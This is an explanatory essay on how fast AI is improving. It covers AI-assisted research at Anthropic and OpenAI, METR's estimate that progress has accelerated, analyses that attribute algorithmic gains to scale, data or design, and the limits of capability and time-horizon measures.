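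Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found a more than twofold gain under every economic model he considered. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

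The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns readers not to treat it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison shows very rapid improvement on a task where someone else sets the goal and a computer can check the result.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They gave several models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the rest of the session, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better in 51 percent of cases and the one from Mythos Preview as better in 64 percent. But Anthropic had picked these moments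 because the researcher's choice was poor. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

In another experiment, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

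In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

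Anthropic estimated the 26 percent figure from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic almost certainly uses AI on a very large scale. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. But the index measures who does the work, and a team can hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing any sooner.

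OpenAI has set target dates for AI systems that can do research. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported at the time. On September 6, 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the system planned for 2028 as one that could set its own research questions, although OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision.

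By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

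### An outside estimate

On September 12, Amodei (2026) made the stronger claim that progress itself has sped up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he called on developers to slow down.

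In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and concluded that its staff survey showed little, because the sample was small, because of how the survey was framed, and because people generally find it hard to judge their own productivity. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

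METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29. In their November 5 report, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025.

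The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Put another way, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed of improvement roughly doubled, which doesn't mean that the models became twice as able.

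METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much less certainty. If that share applies to the added speed, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. Most of that help came from AI assisting researchers, and METR saw only early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

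This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up its own progress, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

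METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The result also depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's own estimate had been 1.7 without the newest of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. He rejects that reading because the unreleased models continue the faster trend. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

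The estimates get smaller as the measurement gets closer to overall progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The staff merged eight times as much code in the spring, while the benchmark scores rose only about twice as fast as before. We would expect such a gap from Amdahl's law, and the gap is a good reason not to quote the larger numbers as the speed of AI progress.

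In medicine, this acceleration mainly benefits products built on general models, as does the growth in computing power. Clinical evidence on those products would also go out of date sooner. If AI progressed twice as fast, a 19-month gap like the one between the release of o1-preview and the Harvard study of it would bring as much change as 38 months did before.

### What the position predicts

If AI is speeding up its own progress, the rate of improvement should keep rising. A higher share of automated work would not be enough to confirm this, because Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while the company's models improved at a constant rate, for instance if computing power were the remaining limit.

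Suppose a model's score used to rise by 10 points a year. If AI's help doubles that rate once, the score rises by 20 points a year from then on, or 100 points in five years. If the rate doubles every year, the gains are 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 points, or 620 in total. METR found one increase, measured over one year, which fits both patterns. Later measurements on the same index could show which is happening. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement.

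Software should also be improving much faster than the earlier studies found. Of the yearly gain of 0.55 units in Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate, 0.30 came from software and 0.25 from computing power. If the total rate is now 1.9 times as high and the contribution from computing power has not changed, software must be adding about 0.80 units a year. Their formula then gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability:

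exp(0.80 / 0.168) ≈ 117

Their original figure was about 6. Even at the low end of METR's interval, 1.5, the fall would be about 30-fold. This calculation is rough because it applies their Llama-based relation to Anthropic's models. Still, a developer should be able to detect a change that large easily, by training a model with current methods on a thirtieth of the compute used a year earlier and checking whether it matches the earlier model.

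Deliberate delays will make the overall rate of AI progress harder to interpret. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he announced on November 30 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. The company has also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. If its models improve more slowly in 2027, the cause could be weak feedback or these delays. Comparing Anthropic with developers that did not wait would help to tell which.

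## Whether software gains can be separated from compute and data

Researchers can separate the contributions of software and computing power only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. If the saving grows with the size of the run, some of the progress credited to software depends on developers continuing to add compute.

Another weakness of the usual measurements is that they count other improvements, above all in training data, as software progress. Researchers don't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that labour and capital don't explain.

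### Replacing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of falling AI prices, and six co-authors looked for the inventions behind one such remainder. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods had helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

Researchers began with a small transformer of 3.6 million weights. In each experiment they replaced one component, retrained the network and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach the same loss. The ratio is the component's compute-equivalent gain. The gain was 1.44 for a newer way of marking each word's position, 1.17 for a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) and 1.67 for a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling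 the numbers inside the network earlier in each layer.

These gains overlapped. When the researchers put back four older components at once, the network should have needed 3.55 times the compute based on the separate gains, but it needed only 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers suggest that parts designed for each other work best together, so an old part may work worse in a modern network than it did in its original one. Swapping in a single old part therefore makes the modern part it replaces seem more valuable than it was.

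They then included rough estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. These were a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which divide a model into many parts and use only a few for each token. The combined factor was about 76 (7.9 × 3 × 1.6 × 2), which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

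To find the missing factor, Gundlach's team trained each type of network at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to 20 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. They fitted a scaling law to each. With C in FLOP, and 1.9 as the loss that no model can avoid, the laws for an LSTM and for a transformer with the older components are:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Older transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

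The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C:

LSTM compute / transformer compute ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

The ratio that measures the transformer's advantage is about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 2.1, so it reaches about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that the researchers use for 2023. The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, because this hundredfold growth comes only from training the same architecture with more compute.

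The researchers themselves put this advantage at a factor of about 1,300, which they divide into two steps. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer accounts for a factor of 352 at the 2023 budget, and correcting the balance between model size and text accounts for another 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models, so that ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the weights but only 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The error made little difference at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but much more in larger runs.

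Everything else, including mixture-of-experts networks, added a factor of 2.6. Together, the improvements explain a 3,360-fold gain out of the 22,000-fold gain to be explained, and the two scale-dependent improvements make up 88 percent of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale. The explained gain averages about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues found. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents could account for the remaining factor of 6.5.

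### Why the baseline matters

If a gain grows with compute, its yearly rate depends on which older method it is compared with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. The formula above gives nearly the same result, because the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and 4.1^0.328 is about 1.6. The same models are always twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all of its weights for every token, so that advantage does not grow.

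Both rates are correct. A developer who still used LSTMs would fall further behind every year, while one who already uses mixture-of-experts transformers would gain nothing new. The second rate is the better guide to the future because no chatbot developer would start from an LSTM today.

The size of the training run also affects the comparison with Moore's law. Moore's law gives 32-fold growth in ten years, far less than the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms. But the researchers estimate that in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have given only about a 20-fold gain. Hardware improving at 36 percent a year, the slowest measured rate for chips, would have gained about as much in ten years (22-fold). However, 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny amount of compute for a language model, about what one H100 chip performs in ten seconds at its full 16-bit speed.

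*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the results to calculate how fast efficiency improved at 10¹⁸ FLOP. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at that scale doubled about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 months for developers whose compute kept growing. Doubling every 13 months is 1.9-fold growth a year, still faster than chips improved on any of the measures described earlier. But nearly all of the gain at that scale comes from the switch to the transformer.

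### How far to trust the extrapolation

The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is more reliable than the estimate of 3,360. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual formula for training compute. The figures for 2023 therefore come from extending the fitted curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho called a similar extrapolation in an earlier version heroic.

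Small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly over such a distance. Gundlach's team increased and decreased the difference between the exponents by 25 percent and recalculated the total. If the curves must still match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that condition, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

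The study may even understate how much software gains depend on scale. It treats the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two other studies in which that advantage grows with compute. Those two disagree widely about its size, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Ho and a co-author estimated that reasoning training improves a model about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would. Forethought thinks this gain probably depends on scale too, because reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers on practice tasks) seems to work poorly in small models, though nobody has properly measured how the gain varies with scale.

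*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their runs were growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have found better methods for small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, a halt in compute growth would slow software progress less than extrapolating from past trends implies.

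### Whether the original estimate was biased

The 22,000-fold figure may also be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how ignoring differences between developers' methods could bias it. Developers probably decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

In Whitfill's example, Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and can release the leading model after training on a modest amount of text, so it has no reason to use more. In a dataset full of such cases, models trained on less text do surprisingly well, so extra text seems to help very little. The formula then overestimates how much progress comes from better methods over time. It underestimates this if the companies with the most text also have the best methods.

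The formula divides the yearly improvement by the exponent for text to get the rate of progress. That exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods constant, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' data. An exponent nine times too small would inflate the estimated rate ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated data in which methods improved by 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when better methods tended to go with more text and 93 percent when they tended to go with less, though the exact numbers depend on his assumptions.

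In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) partly address this problem by estimating each major developer's efficiency separately. They analysed 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Over the same period, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

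That share is probably too high for the industry as a whole. The 5,000-fold increase is measured from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was not the largest model of its time, to GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. If compute had grown at its usual fivefold a year, it would have risen about 13-fold over the period. Compute would then account for 56 percent of the combined growth from compute and the 7.5-fold gain in shared methods, measured on a logarithmic scale.

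Mertens and colleagues found that, for major developers' models below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a low score on the test fell 50-fold in about two years. This may not contradict the finding that small training runs benefit least from better algorithms, because the "small" models here still used more than 10²¹ FLOP, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁶ in the comparison with Moore's law. Their developers could also use better data and larger models to train them, while Gundlach's team trained every network on the same text.

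Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that people misread the published halving times as a steady stream of better algorithms. He imagines developers switching from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only training larger transformers until 2025. In his view, Ho and colleagues' method could show a further tenfold improvement over those years even though no algorithm had changed. A reader replied that the method can in principle separate the effects of better algorithms and more compute, because the data include many models with different dates and amounts of compute, but conceded that date and compute are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

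Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance, have saved less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. As a rough check, he compares GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests this could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, multiplied by 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the machines and 8 from better data. Only the 600-fold total comes from actual costs, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, says he is no expert on the subject.

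### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) had already argued that most of the gains attributed to algorithms came from better data. By his account, the large laboratories hardly changed their network designs and training methods between 2022 and 2024 but greatly improved their data. They moved from barely filtered web pages to text chosen or generated for the tasks that benchmarks test, and paid experts, including doctors, to write questions and example answers. Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, and expected the data to explain most of the improvement.

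In September 2026, Patel and Han, whom *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites on the effect of newer datasets, published an experiment that measured gains from data and from model recipes separately. A recipe here means a model's design and training method. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

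Patel and Han describe the gains from recipe and data as mostly independent, but they tested this on benchmark scores. Measured in compute, the gains overlap. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the total in the experiments with single components.

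The experiment is also small, and its results depend on which recipe and collection are chosen to represent each year. Patel and Han expect better data to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped small runs, but not filtering worked best with enough compute.

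One result suggests that the best training data depends on the test. Training on The Pile, a collection that includes papers from the medical database PubMed, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist of ordinary English prose, so specialist material may help little. The order might have been different on a medical test.

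Better data and scale dependence probably explain different estimates. The figure from Ho and colleagues includes gains from better data, but it is based on how well models predict text, and Byrnes points out that better training data improve this only slightly. Scale dependence therefore more likely explains most of the 22,000. The higher estimates, such as sixfold or 16-fold a year, are based on benchmark scores, which developers can raise directly by choosing suitable data. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that both explanations matter but isn't sure the numbers support either one. He notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explain more easily than scale dependence does.

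Distillation makes software gains even harder to separate from compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent 30-fold software gain comes from that earlier compute.

### The reply that data work is software

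A good reply to Millidge is that better data still count as software progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defines such progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, which includes getting the same result from less text because the text is better. Readers of Byrnes's article added that data and algorithms are hard to separate, since algorithms produce synthetic training text, and practice tasks for reasoning models would be useless without the reinforcement learning that uses them.

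The reply is right about past gains, and a clinic that pays for answers has no reason to care whether filtering or a new network design made them cheaper. But the source matters for forecasts. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Data from experts cost money, as compute does. Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

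### Who benefits from faster software

The table gives the yearly gains on a common scale. Chips improved 1.36- to 1.62-fold a year on the measures described earlier.

| Source | Compute | What counts as software | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Rising to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023 | Network design and balance of model and text | 2.1 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Algorithms, about 20-fold in ten years | 1.35 times |
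| Forethought | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Algorithms since 2017, including the transformer | 1.9 times |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Not fixed | Learning algorithms since the transformer, a guess | 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Model recipes only | 1.24 times |
| Patel and Han | Fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Model recipes and data | 1.57 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Many sizes | All improvements shared by the field | 3.5 times |

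For companies that kept enlarging their training runs, software improved faster than chips. But much of the software gain existed only because their compute was growing, so it can't count as a separate cause of progress. This weakens software as an alternative explanation to computing power, at least for pre-training up to 2023.

A developer with a small, fixed budget who already uses transformers, such as a university hospital training its own small language model, has gained much less. New designs alone have improved more slowly than chips, while designs and data together have improved at about the same pace as chips.

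Most hospitals and clinics pay for models that others have trained. For them, the more relevant figure is the threefold yearly fall in price after accounting for cheaper hardware, which doesn't depend on how researchers attribute the gains. Byrnes attributes this fall mainly to companies distilling ever better large models into small ones. If he is right, the price of a small model will keep falling at that rate only while some company can afford to train better large ones.

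## Whether capability can be said to double

Training compute and the price of an answer can double because they are counted in operations and dollars. Ability is harder to count. A claim that something has doubled requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which equal ratios mean the same thing everywhere. The number of transistors on a chip fits such a scale because zero means no transistors and a chip with 200 billion has twice as many as one with 100 billion.

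Exam scores have no true zero, because a score of zero shows only that every question was too hard. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 80, doubling the score. If the exam had included another 100 easy questions that both models got right, the scores would have been 140 and 180, a rise of 29 percent.

Percentages of completed tasks have a similar problem. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The success rate doubled, but the failure rate fell only from 77 to 54 percent, a factor of 1.4. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, a factor of 2.7. The factor for the same seven months therefore depends on which tasks are chosen and whether successes or failures are counted.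 A success rate of 46 percent can also double only once more, to 92 percent, because it cannot exceed 100.

### One year of progress on two scales

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which the section on software used to estimate algorithmic progress, places models and tests on one common line. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

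score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The slope α shows how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. Equal steps in capability add less and less to the score near the top, so the method can still compare models when an easy test no longer separates them.

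The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models and searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction. Multiplying every C and D by the same number makes no difference either, if every slope is divided by that number. To settle on one set, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

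Both the zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, 66 percent more. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units, and the two models score about 126 and 150 on it, a difference of 19 percent. Neither percentage measures how much better GPT-5 is.

Differences are more informative than ratios. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change that. Likewise, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, but a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10. Comparing gaps still assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could change the distances between the models without changing their order.

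A single capability score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Claude models did better than their scores predict on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. The overall score could therefore mislead a hospital that wants a model to read scans.

The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By Epoch AI's calculations, the best ECI score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Both measures rise by roughly the same amount each year. At 15 points a year, the best ECI score would take ten years to go from 150 to 300, but the later models would be "twice as capable" only because of where Epoch AI set the zero.

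Ho, Denain and colleagues then compared their scores with METR's time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a formula to some of the models and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon in METR's January 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
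| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

Because C is in an exponent, adding to it multiplies the horizon. A year's gain of 0.55 gives

exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6

so the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles every ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or about 4 months. The paper's main text says about 5 months, while its own footnote works out about 4. The formula supports the footnote, and 5 months matches the slow end of the interval.

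The S-shaped curve gives a third way to measure progress, by the odds of success (successes divided by failures). On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a year's gain of 0.55 multiplies the odds by e^0.55, or 1.7, so they double every 15 months, which is not far from Pearl's yearly rate. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, they double in under 8 months. One year of progress is therefore a fixed step on one scale, a 1.7-fold rise on another and a 7.6-fold rise on a third.

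### How METR measures task length

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of work to more than 20 hours, and a computer can check the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, or uses an expert estimate where it has no reliable times.

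Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on the time people need instead of the models' own scores, so its scale has a true zero and a natural unit.

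The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, whose horizon was then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

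### How fast the horizon has doubled

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR, who introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated.

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth a year |
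|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

The fastest and slowest rows differ by almost a factor of five in yearly growth. Part of the difference comes from faster progress in the later years. But adding new tasks by itself shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. On the enlarged suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

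Later estimates fall between these extremes. Anthropic's June 2026 essay gives a doubling time of roughly four months, as does a November article in MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year. The conversion from the Rosetta Stone score gives nearly the same rate, as expected, since its formula comes from METR's own time horizons.

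Ho, Denain and colleagues also found that their capability score began rising faster in April 2024, going from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Reasoning models, which appeared later that year, are a likely cause. However, the same procedure also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated datasets that had none, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

### The correction and the ceiling

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software had penalized steep curves, which made all of them a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50 percent at too long a task length, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

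The January table predates the correction, but the correction would barely change the long-term trend. In that table, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is 6.5 doublings at about 5.0 months each. Reducing the later value by a full 20 percent lengthens the average doubling time to 5.2 months.

A single model's horizon is much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Small changes to the data can also shift the estimate in unexpected ways. When a METR researcher altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better record on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and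 it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

These problems arise because the suite has few long tasks. None would take a person more than 30 hours, and METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 that take at least 8 hours. *How to game the METR plot* raises a similar objection to the 2025 results, which depended on only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite can show that Opus 4.6 is far ahead of GPT-4, but not whether the next model's horizon is double that of Opus 4.6.

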